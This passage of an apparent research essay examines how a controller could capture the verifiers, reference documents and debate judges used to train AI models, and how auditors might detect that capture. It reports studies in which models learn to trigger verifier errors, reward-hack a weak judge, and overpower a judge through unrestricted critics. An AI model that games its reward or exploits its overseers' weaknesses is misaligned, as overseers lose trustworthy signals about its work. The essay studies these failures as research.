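Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.8 for the true answer and 0.2 for the official one, which is false. The verifier gives the official answer a reward of 1 and the true answer a reward of 0. If β is 0.5, the official answer's 0.2 is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, to give 1.48. The true answer stays at 0.8, because exp(0) is 1. After rescaling, the official answer's probability is 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.8), or about 65%. If β is 0.25, the multiplier is exp(4), or about 55, and the official answer's probability rises to about 93%.

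The penalty therefore slows the model's move to the official answer, but only because the model started out mostly right. If the starting model had already learned the official position from scripted news, the same penalty would help preserve that position.

The formula also shows a limit on the controller's power. An answer that starts with a probability of 0 stays at 0, whatever its reward. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this kind of training can strengthen what a model already produces but can't reliably add anything new. If the controller's position never appears in the model's answers, the controller would first have to teach it another way, for example by training the model on documents that state it.

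### Why a captured model is harder to repair than a captured index

An operator can repair a captured retrieval index by replacing it. Training against a captured verifier, however, puts the official position into the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Replacing the verifier then stops further damage but does not change the weights.

In theory, an honest verifier can reverse the effect. In the example with β at 0.25, the true answer has fallen to about 7%. Rewarding it in the same way raises its probability relative to the false answer by the same factor, which brings it back to exactly 80%. But someone has to know which questions the captured verifier affected, know the right answers, and be able to retrain the model.

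The model also has to produce the true answer occasionally, or the honest verifier will have nothing to reward. With eight attempts per question, an answer with a probability of 7% appears at least once in a little over 40% of cases, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 1%. When the true answer never appears, all eight answers get the same score, and Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that the model learns nothing from such a group.

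Restrictions in the weights are also present in every copy of a model. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in whether the place was China, a foreign country or somewhere fictional. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the place was China. They also refused more often when a request could help people organise, even peacefully and in support of the government.

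The gap between China and other places appeared even among open-weight models. Liu and colleagues can't tell which stage of development produced it, so the gap is not evidence about verifiers specifically.

### Random mistakes and captured ones

All verifiers make mistakes, but training can often succeed despite them. Rad and colleagues show that the direction of learning depends on the verifier's truth advantage, A, which they call J. If J is positive, the model moves towards correct answers. If it is zero, the model doesn't improve, and if it is negative, incorrect answers come to dominate. In their theory, a positive but low J slows learning without changing where the model ends up. When they trained a small model to write Python programs and artificially corrupted the scores, its results changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

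The theory deals with one question at a time, so a controller who usually tells the truth can still teach a model falsehoods. In the worked example, an agreement rate of 0.8 gave an overall A of 0.54, well above zero, but the captured verifier has a J of 0.9 on questions where the official position is true and −0.9 where it is false. With enough training, the model would give the official answer to both kinds of question, so it would be right on 80% of questions and reliably wrong on the rest.

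Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describe an experiment that seems to contradict this. Researchers reversed the verifier's scores on 40% of the maths questions used in training, but the model's result on a maths test rose from 4.8% to 72.0%. With no scores reversed, it reached 75.9%. The likely explanation is that the 60% scored correctly taught general skills that helped with other questions, while the reversed scores rewarded wrong answers that had little in common. A controller's false answers are more likely to support one another, so the model learns a consistent story, for example that the smelter is clean, the water is safe and the ministry's tests are thorough.

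Errors that follow a pattern do far more damage. In another experiment in the survey, the verifier wrongly accepted answers to arithmetic problems if they contained the word "python". The model's first-attempt success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome depends more on whether a model can learn to trigger an error than on how common the error is at first. A model can easily learn to trigger errors that favour the official position, because it only has to state that position.

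Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer can't tell which accepted answers are wrong from the training record alone, even if it includes every question, answer, score and change to the model. If the same verifier is used in two worlds, one where the official answer is true and one where it is false, it gives the same scores in both. The model therefore learns the same things, and the two records are identical.

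The proof assumes a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. A captured verifier rejects some, but the two records would still match. Moya and colleagues also show that the penalty for moving away from the starting model can't guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers, because it uses no information about correctness.

Their remedy is to have someone with independent knowledge check a sample of the accepted answers and use the results to correct the training. In their experiment with a language model, this reversed a decline in correctness that the verifier's rising scores had hidden. The auditor's knowledge, like an answer key, has to come from outside the captured base.

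### Rewards for factual answers

Few questions about the world have an answer that a simple program can check, so researchers have built rewards from reference material. They began with tests for finished models. FActScore (2023) splits a biography into single claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (2024) covers other subjects and checks claims against web search results. VeriScore (2024) also uses web search, but considers only verifiable claims. Each test treats its reference as correct, and researchers soon used the scores in training.

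Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, made VeriScore part of a reward that the model receives for each new answer:

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's)

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the search results support. The first part rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. λ and μ set how much the second and third parts count. The researchers added the third part because models learned to score well with useless answers. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one model called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

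With the full reward, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests, while answers contained 23% more supported claims. The references were Google Search results, and another language model decided whether they supported each claim.

Chen, Asai and colleagues used a simpler reward, which scores an answer 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. They call the documents "reliable", but these were up to ten web pages per question that they found through Google and saved before training. The reward cut the rate of incorrect claims in long answers by 39.3%. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) treats both rewards as standard baselines for newer methods.

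A controller would have to tamper with the documents differently for each reward. The table shows what would happen in Varnholt to the true claim that 21 of 60 tested homes exceeded the lead limit and to the false claim that every tested home was within it:

| Documents available to the verifier | Reward for supported claims | Reward for avoiding contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| The university study | The true claim earns reward | The true claim passes and the false one fails |
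| Nothing about the tested homes | Neither claim earns reward | Both claims pass |
| Only a ministry page denying the finding | The false claim earns reward | The false claim passes and the true one fails |

Under the first reward, the ministry only has to get the study removed. The true claim then counts as unsupported and lowers the answer's accuracy score, so the reward favours leaving it out. Under the second, the ministry has to publish a denial. But a model can also avoid contradicting the denial by not mentioning the homes, so training may produce silence instead of a lie. Chen, Asai and colleagues wanted their model to acknowledge gaps in its knowledge, but if the documents are captured, the same training could teach it to leave out awkward facts.

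KnowRL, a method for short questions with a stored answer, makes this incentive explicit. Among other rewards, it gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If the stored answer is official and false, the model scores higher by declining to answer than by telling the truth.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that trains a model without searching the web. It bases the reward on what the starting model already knows and can state correctly, after a separate step verifies that knowledge. A controller can't influence this reward by publishing new pages during training. But if the starting model learned an official falsehood from its training data, the method depends on the verification step to catch it.

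There is also some doubt about how well factuality rewards work. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five training methods, including KnowRL and Meta's, and applied them to the same small model. They found almost no significant improvement over the untrained version. Their test of Meta's method used only a tenth of the original amount of training, so it doesn't refute Meta's result.

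Amatya and colleagues also found that changing the source of evidence affected the factuality scores more than any of the training methods did. A controller who captured only the reference might therefore make a model look much more or less accurate without changing the model.

### China's pre-release tests

A government can also decide what a developer's tests should measure. The companion to China's training-data standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also sets tests for a chatbot's answers. It describes three banks of test questions, which developers should update at least once a month:

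| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum number tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The third bank includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything political. The model has to answer many of these questions without harming the national image, so the easiest way to pass is to train it to give answers the government finds acceptable.

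As with the training data, accuracy has no pass mark, and an inspector only checks that developers have taken steps to improve it.

The tests can become a verifier because the standard suggests using the question bank to "optimize the model" and then testing it again. The standard also lists reinforcement learning, the kind of training described above, as one way to fix problems that appear after release. It isn't publicly known how many developers train their models directly on test scores.

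These banks are a looser form of control than an official answer key, because the standard lists kinds of content to avoid and developers write the questions and scoring rules. The first test also leaves some room for dissent. A developer needs only 50 questions on each of three risks: subverting the state, harming national interests or image, and separatism. That makes 150 out of 2,000, so a model could fail all of them and still reach 90%. The refusal test is stricter. It requires at least 20 questions on each of those risks, or 60 out of 500, and a model that answered all 60 would normally fail.

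Developers can also draw on ready-made collections of approved values. *C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents 257,609 short rules of behaviour based on China's "core socialist values". The sources include Western collections of moral rules, a Chinese question-and-answer site and the *People's Daily*. Reviewers checked 36,000 of the rules by hand, found only 204 conflicts with the official framework, and rewrote the conflicting rules where they could.

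Wu and colleagues had one model write questions based on the rules and answer them without seeing the rules again, then trained smaller models on 5,000 of the results. This raised one model's score on a Chinese test of moral judgement from 81.5% to 86.1%. A developer could also use the rules as a verifier, which Wu and colleagues did not do, and directly reward answers that agree with them.

Such a reward would probably change foreign models most on politics. Wu and colleagues gave seven models a choice between an action based on a C-VARC rule, one based on a conflicting rule from a Western collection, and an irrelevant option. On drugs, suicide, firearms, prejudice and surrogacy, the models chose the C-VARC option in an average of 72% to 99.6% of cases per subject. On politics, the average was 57%. Each of the three Chinese models chose the C-VARC option in at least 80% of political cases,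 but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 29% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 25%. The five Chinese participants averaged 86% on these cases.

These preferences concern values, so they don't show which models are more accurate. The original version, *CVC* (2025), claimed in its abstract that the results confirmed the corpus's "universality". The current version covers politics separately and includes a warning not to treat the framework as universal.

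### Which verifiers are hard to capture?

An independent anchor is a check whose result the controller can't set. Verifiers differ in how close they come to this, and the table starts with those that are hardest to capture:

| Verifier | What decides the score | How a controller could still influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The rules of logic | By choosing or mistranslating the statement to prove |
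| Program tests | What the code does when it runs | By writing weak or slanted tests |
| Resolved forecast | A later event | By controlling the report of that event |
| Document-based score | Retrieved text | By adding, removing or reordering documents |
| Official answer key | The controller's position | By changing the key |

Even a proof checker leaves some room for error. Lean, a widely used one, confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the original question. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 flaws, including statements that were true for trivial reasons. The auditors had mechanically proved 398 of these flaws.

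Program tests are easier to influence because somebody has to decide what the right output is. A test that checks whether a program sorts a list correctly is hard to slant. But if a tax office writes the tests for a tax calculator and gets the law wrong, a program has to make the same mistake to pass. Tests can also have serious weaknesses that have no political direction. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, an attacker in one study in the survey found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

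The table therefore ranks by independence, not accuracy. A language model used as a verifier is often inaccurate as well as easy to influence. On one set of maths problems, such a model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a simple rule-based program accepted none. Model verifiers belong near the document-based scores because they rely on what they have read. Debate judges belong there too when developers use their decisions as rewards. Adding more models may help little, since Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

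Forecasts are the most useful anchor for many public questions. Forethought considers forecasting accuracy a relatively straightforward source of truth, because later events show whether a model's prediction was right. A controller can't edit the record of events that haven't happened yet, but it may control the official account once they have.

Suppose a developer rewards a model for predicting whether inflation will be below 3% in December, and uses the national statistics office's figure to decide. If the government dictates that figure, the model learns to predict the government's announcements, and even an excellent record is weak evidence about actual prices. To check forecasts of exports, the developer could use the importing countries' customs records instead, but many domestic figures have no outside source. Forecasts about the distant future are also of little use in training because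 they take too long to resolve.

The most independent verifiers can answer few of the questions that controllers care about. A proof checker, for example, can't establish whether Varnholt's tap water is safe. An independent laboratory can measure the lead in a sample, and the ministry can't change the result. But if the ministry chooses which homes to sample, it has the same power as the prosecutor who chose his own tests.

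## Does debate still favour the truth before a captured judge?

When a model trains against a captured verifier, no other participant can point out the verifier's errors. In debate, a second model can argue against the first before the judge rules. But if a controller has captured the judge, the second model has to persuade a judge who already believes the official position, has reasons to uphold it, or can check claims only against the controller's files.

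### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which model gave the most useful true information. One model's win is the other's loss, and training makes winning behaviour more likely. The models may give the same answer, so neither has to lie.

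In one of their examples, two models debate where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first model points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to weigh every fact about both places, because each model picks the objection it expects to weaken the other's case most.

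The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two players argued for different digits and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time.

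### What do the proofs guarantee?

There is also a mathematical argument for debate. If a single model presents a solution, a judge with limited time can settle only questions whose solutions are quick to check. The same judge, watching two perfect players debate, can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take an astronomical number of steps.

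Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many there are up to 100, and the judge can add and check whether a single number is prime. The right answer is 25. A model that claims 26 also has to give a count for each half, for example 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Its opponent picks the half with the mistake, the model has to divide that half too, and so on until they disagree about one number, such as 91. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and the model that claimed 26 loses.

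Suppose the judge looks numbers up in an official list of primes that wrongly includes 91. The debate follows the same steps, but the model that claimed 26 now wins, because a model that answers 25 loses as soon as its opponent points to 91. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable judge exists for each question. Perfect play before this judge gives the right answer to a different question, which is how many numbers are on the list.

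The original theory put no limit on the debaters' computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computing power, even against an opponent with no limit. In one version, a model writes out its full reasoning, the opponent disputes a step, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is.

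These proofs represent human judgement, together with outside information such as search results and sensor readings, as an oracle, O, which answers whatever the judge asks. The correct answer is, by definition, whatever a given procedure outputs when O answers its queries. In the version that allows human judgements to vary, a debater who defends that answer wins at least 60% of the time against any opponent, and repeating the debate raises the figure.

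In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a model reviews research on caffeine and learning and must exclude studies with clear flaws. For each study, it estimates how likely a person is to see such a flaw. If its opponent challenges an estimate, human raters examine the study, and the model wins if its estimate is close enough to the share of raters who see the flaw.

A review of the evidence on Varnholt's tap water could follow the same procedure. If the ministry has persuaded 90% of the raters that the university study is flawed, a model that estimates 90% wins the challenge and one that estimates 10% loses. The study then drops out of the review. The debate's proof of the official position is sound, because the procedure does lead to that position when those raters answer the queries.

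The proof can tolerate small errors in O. If the probability of each answer changes by at most a certain amount, the probability of the final verdict changes by less than K times that amount, where K measures how sensitive the procedure is to such changes. If K is 2, for example, changes of up to one percentage point in the answer probabilities change the verdict's probability by less than two points. But if the ministry moves the raters from 10% to 90% on the one study that matters, the limit is 160 points, which is more than any probability can change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when O answers some queries incorrectly.

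Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, also observe that formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct. In their own method, a person checks details of a single model's answer. Suppose a conference timetable has to meet 50 requirements and breaks at least one. Checking one requirement at random then has at least a 2% chance of exposing a failure, whatever the model writes, and further checks raise the chance. This guarantee doesn't define truth by human judgements, but the person still has to compare the timetable with records of rooms and speakers. A controller who can edit those records can reduce the 2% to zero.

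### Beliefs, incentives and documents

A judge may sincerely believe the official position, perhaps after years of reading scripted news or, if the judge is a model, after training on it. Irving and colleagues worried about this because of belief bias, people's tendency to rate arguments by whether they already agree with the conclusion. An honest argument may also rest on a premise that the judge doesn't accept but both debaters do, so neither debater has a reason to defend it. Even so, a judge who wants to be right may change their mind.

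A judge with captured incentives may know the truth and rule against it. A ministry employee could lose their job over a verdict the ministry dislikes, and a company's model may have instructions to uphold the company's view. The debate game specifies rewards for the debaters but none for the judge. It assumes that the judge is trying to follow the rules, so better arguments can't help when the judge decides on other grounds.

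An honest and open-minded judge can still depend on captured documents. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the material the debaters reveal "cannot be a lie". They point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a hidden coin landed heads or tails.

Suppose a program checks every quotation in the Varnholt debate against an approved archive. The ministry's press release is in the archive, so quotations from it pass. If the university study isn't there, an accurate quotation from it fails, and the judge may conclude that the honest debater made it up.

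The digit experiment shows on a small scale how missing evidence can help a liar. Players could reveal only pixels that contained ink, and the successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues think the ink rule was probably responsible, because without it an honest player could have pointed to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. As in Lipman and Seppi's theorem, an opponent who knows the truth also needs a way to prove it.

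### How much capture does it take?

The following numbers are invented, apart from a starting point close to the result with digits. Suppose an honest debater wins 85% of debates before a fair judge. In a share c of debates, the judge instead rules for a false official position, whatever the debaters say. The honest debater then wins with probability

0.85 × (1 − c)

Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges as one remedy for belief bias, so the table also shows the result with three judges whose rulings are independent of one another.

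| Share of captured rulings, c | Honesty wins before one judge | Honesty wins before a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 64% |
| 0.41 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 39% |

The models can choose which answer to defend, so debate favours the truth only if an honest model beats a dishonest one more than half the time. If both models tell the truth and are equally skilled, each wins half their debates. When c is 0.3, a model that switches to the official falsehood wins only 40%, so it does better to stay honest. When c is above 0.41, a model that switches wins more than half, so training rewards the switch.

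Once both models defend the falsehood, each again wins half the debates. A model that went back to defending the truth would win less than half, so training doesn't push either model back. A majority vote then makes things worse, because it amplifies whichever side already has the advantage.

The threshold depends on how often the honest debater won before the capture. An honest debater who wins every fair debate keeps the advantage until half of the rulings are captured, whereas one who wins 60% loses it at about 17%. Like truth advantage, c has to be calculated separately for each field.

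### Judges who start out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate helps judges who hold mistaken beliefs. The debates covered ten scientific and technical subjects, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

About half of the judges began with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one, such as that nobody had managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. The false statement always fitted the false belief. The 507 human participants were split among five versions of the experiment. In one version, a single adviser argued for one of the statements and the judge could ask questions.

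| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who talked to a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with a true belief, after a debate | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief, after a debate | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with a false belief, after a debate | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief, after a debate | 3.5% | 20.2% |

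The human result is encouraging and statistically significant, but Carro and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which most people have no firm views. Someone who has heard the official position on a subject for years would probably be harder to persuade. The advantage was also small. If the honest side won 57.6% of debates before a fair judge, capturing 13% of the rulings would remove its advantage.

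Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it started with, perhaps because a judge who hears both sides can always find an argument for what it already thinks. A single adviser, who argued for the true statement in half of the sessions and the false one in the rest, moved it away from its starting belief. Accuracy rose from 11% to 21% among judges that started with a false belief, but fell from 92% to 75% among those that started with a true one.

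A system prompt gave the model judges their beliefs and told them to answer from the assigned perspective but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues admit that the models may have seen these instructions as conflicting. A model that sticks to a false belief because of its instructions is at least as close to captured incentives as to captured beliefs, so the figures for models may reflect both. The researchers also tried to strengthen the beliefs of three small open models by changing their internal activity, and debate didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of them.

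Debate did not reliably help the model judges, even when they had no assigned belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little.

### When does a critic help a weak judge?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested judges who could check an answer for themselves. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. They compared this judge with one who heard only the proposer defend its solution.

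The researchers tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Scores rose mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference.

Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims instead of treating them as testimony. Both conditions failed in the two pairs where the critic didn't help, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. They present this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

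The second condition could work against the truth if a controller has captured the documents. A judge can check a critic's example of a program failing by working through the program, but has to look up a critic's claim that 21 of 60 homes in Varnholt have too much lead in their water. A judge who checks every claim against the ministry's archive would reject this one, while a less careful judge who believed the critic would get it right.

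### What happens when debaters train against a judge?

The experiments so far used models that had already finished training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tests whether training a model through debate prevents reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well.

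Researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and stayed unchanged. In the ordinary setup, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate setup, the model being trained also played a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

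In ordinary training, the model's solutions got worse while its rewards kept rising. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer in debate training, where accuracy reached 74.7% and then held up. Ordinary training peaked at 72.6%, and a model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

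These results depended on restricting the critic. In early trials without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting a weakness in the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce debaters that exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a word limit is unlikely to help with a captured judge, because a debater can state the official position in one sentence.

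The researchers also gave the debaters instructions that conflicted with their rewards. They told the solver to give wrong answers, but it learned to solve the problems correctly because correct solutions won more often. The critic learned to attack correct solutions, even though they had told it to confirm them, because it got no reward for agreeing. It's reassuring that rewards override bad instructions when the judge is reasonably accurate, but with a captured judge they would presumably override an instruction to be truthful too.

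In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward the critic for persuading the judge to reach the right verdict. The critic improved slowly, although it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained only for that. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent. A judge who believes an official position may be even harder to convince than one with no stake in a maths problem.

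### Do more judges help?

Carro and colleagues found that when groups of people decided by majority vote, their accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the votes of more confident judges counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Groups of models gained much less. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change its final accuracy. In panels of copies of one model, discussion mostly made judges conform to the majority. In such panels with three judges, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer 17.7% of the time.

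Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. These judges also had different assigned personas, so the improvement may not have come from the mix of models.

*SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judged whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 points more than the best single judge, because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes. Models from different companies could also make the same mistakes if they use the same captured index or learned from the same scripted articles.

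### Testing the other captures

The three main 2026 experiments all leave out the controller. The mistaken beliefs in the study by Carro and colleagues are the closest to captured beliefs, but they didn't result from a campaign to spread an official position. The other two studies used weak judges on tasks with independent answer keys. None of the three gave judges altered documents or rewarded them for false rulings, so the effects of captured documents and captured incentives remain largely untested.

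Researchers could test how debate works with captured documents by letting two debaters read a complete set of texts while the judge and the quote-checker use a copy with one important passage missing. They could then measure how often the honest debater still wins and whether it finds another way to prove its case.

To test captured incentives, researchers could pay some human judges for accurate rulings and others for rulings that match an assigned position, then estimate c from the difference between the groups. They could then train debaters with judges at several levels of capture. If the worked example is right, the debaters should stay honest until honesty wins only about half the time, and then begin to defend the official position.

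## How can capture be detected?

In the earlier worked example, a method scored 95% against its own evidence base whether the official positions were all true or all false, so such a score doesn't detect capture.

An auditor with an independent answer key can detect capture, but has to ask about the right subjects. If the controller lies on only 5% of questions, the system's accuracy against the facts falls from 95% to 90.5%. An auditor who knows that an honest system would score 95%, and who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about 180 randomly chosen questions for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. On the questions the controller lies about, accuracy falls from 95% to 5%, so five of those would usually be enough.

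An auditor is also least likely to have an answer key for those questions. Without one, the auditor can still compare official claims with a related measurement, look for sources that copied one another, compare old and new versions of a page, or change one detail of a question and see whether the answer changes.

### Growth figures and night-time lights

Governments of all kinds like to report strong economic growth, and outsiders can rarely recalculate a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official figures with satellite measurements of light at night. Places generally become brighter as their economies grow, and governments would struggle to fake the light.

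He first estimated how much reported GDP grows in democracies for a given increase in light, then checked whether the same increase goes with more reported growth in autocracies. In a made-up example, if 10% more light goes with 3% reported growth in democracies and about 4% in autocracies, the autocracies may be overstating their growth by about a third.

The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so they would report true growth of 2% as 2.7%. Over 21 years, an economy that had grown by 52% would appear to have grown by 75%.

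The gap could also mean that light and growth are related differently in autocracies for reasons other than exaggeration. Martinez found that differences in economic structure and level of development did not explain the gap. In a 2018 draft, Martinez also reported that it was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had lost its eligibility for foreign aid. Governments have more reason to exaggerate growth at those times.

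The most telling evidence comes from the components of GDP. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), Martinez explained that autocracies exaggerate public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot verify, but leave their trade figures alone because third parties can check them. Differences in how countries use electric light would not obviously produce that pattern.

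### How good are the lights as a measure?

Gibson (2021), in *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer*, says that the older satellites, which Martinez mainly used, blurred the light, lacked calibration and could not distinguish between very bright places. Data from a newer sensor predicted GDP 80% better across 269 European regions. But in a later comparison that used county and township data, Gibson (2025) found no consistent improvement from newer sensors, and farming in particular showed up poorly.

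Gibson and Boe-Gibson add that night-time lights are better for comparing places than for tracking changes over time, which studies of growth require. Measurement errors could make autocracies look dishonest only if the errors were systematically different there, for example because more people worked in farming.

The relationship between light and growth also differs between countries. Roger (2018), in *Blinded by the Light?*, found that it varies too much for researchers to apply a single figure to all of them. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) shows that the measured relationship also depends on the size of the areas compared and how unevenly activity is spread within them. Both findings make it risky to correct one country's growth rate with an average from other countries.

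The democracies used as a baseline may overstate their growth too. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) used lights to examine democracies alone, and found that overstated growth tended to come before a rise in support for the government. If democracies overstated growth by 5%, the 35% would be what autocracies add on top of that, and the total overstatement in autocracies would be about 42%.

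Comparing ranks relies less on an exact relationship between GDP and night-time light. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025), a study of false GDP figures from cities, ranks the cities each year by reported GDP and separately by light. A city that ranks 10th for GDP and 60th for light deserves a closer look, though it might have many office workers and few street lamps. The study also checks its main measure against documented cases of falsification, which is sensible for any test of this kind.

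Martinez's result is therefore good evidence that autocracies as a group exaggerate growth, but weak evidence about any one country in any one year. The same limit would apply to an auditor who used night-time lights to check a chatbot's answers about growth. The auditor would need to find a consistent lean towards the official figures across, say, fifty countries, because a single suspicious answer would be weak evidence of capture.

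### Why shared mistakes reveal copying

Where no measurement exists, people often count how many sources agree, which works badly if the sources copied one another. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) describes how to detect copying from the answers alone. Shared mistakes suggest copying more strongly than shared correct answers do, because careful sources will often agree on the one right answer but seldom make the same mistake independently when there are many ways to be wrong.

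Suppose two websites answer the same five questions and agree on all of them. Each question has one right answer and ten equally likely wrong ones, and a site working independently is wrong 20% of the time. A site that copies takes 80% of its answers from the other. Before looking at the answers, an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that one site copied.

| What the sites share on one question | Probability if independent | Probability if one copied | How much this raises the odds of copying |
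|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 times |
| The same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | about 40 times |

The auditor starts with odds of 1 to 4 and, for each question, multiplies them by the matching figure in the last column. If all five shared answers are right, the chance of copying rises only from 20% to 38%. If one is wrong, it rises to 95%, and if two are wrong, to 99.9%. One shared mistake is as strong a sign of copying as about 20 shared right answers.

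This calculation requires knowing which answers are right, which is what the auditor wanted to find out. To get around this, Dong and colleagues' program starts with an estimate of who copied whom, gives copied answers less weight, and picks the answer with the most support for each question. It then uses those answers to improve its estimate of the copying, and repeats the process until the results settle. In their small example, two sources shared three true answers, and the estimated chance of copying between them fell from 87% in the first round to 18% in the second. For three other sources that shared false answers, the estimate stayed at 97% or more.

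They also tried the method on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for their books. Among 100 books whose covers the researchers could check, a simple majority vote got the authors right for 71. The best version of their program, which also accounted for each shop's accuracy and for similar spellings, got 89 right.

### How copies escape detection

Dong and colleagues then tried to defeat their own method. They added a group of falsifiers to 25 simulated sources. One falsifier made up a false answer and the others repeated it. When the others copied everything exactly, even 1,000 falsifiers could not get one false answer accepted. But four were enough if the first was right about everything else and the others copied only 80% of their remaining answers from it. The group needed more than 700 members to falsify five answers this way.

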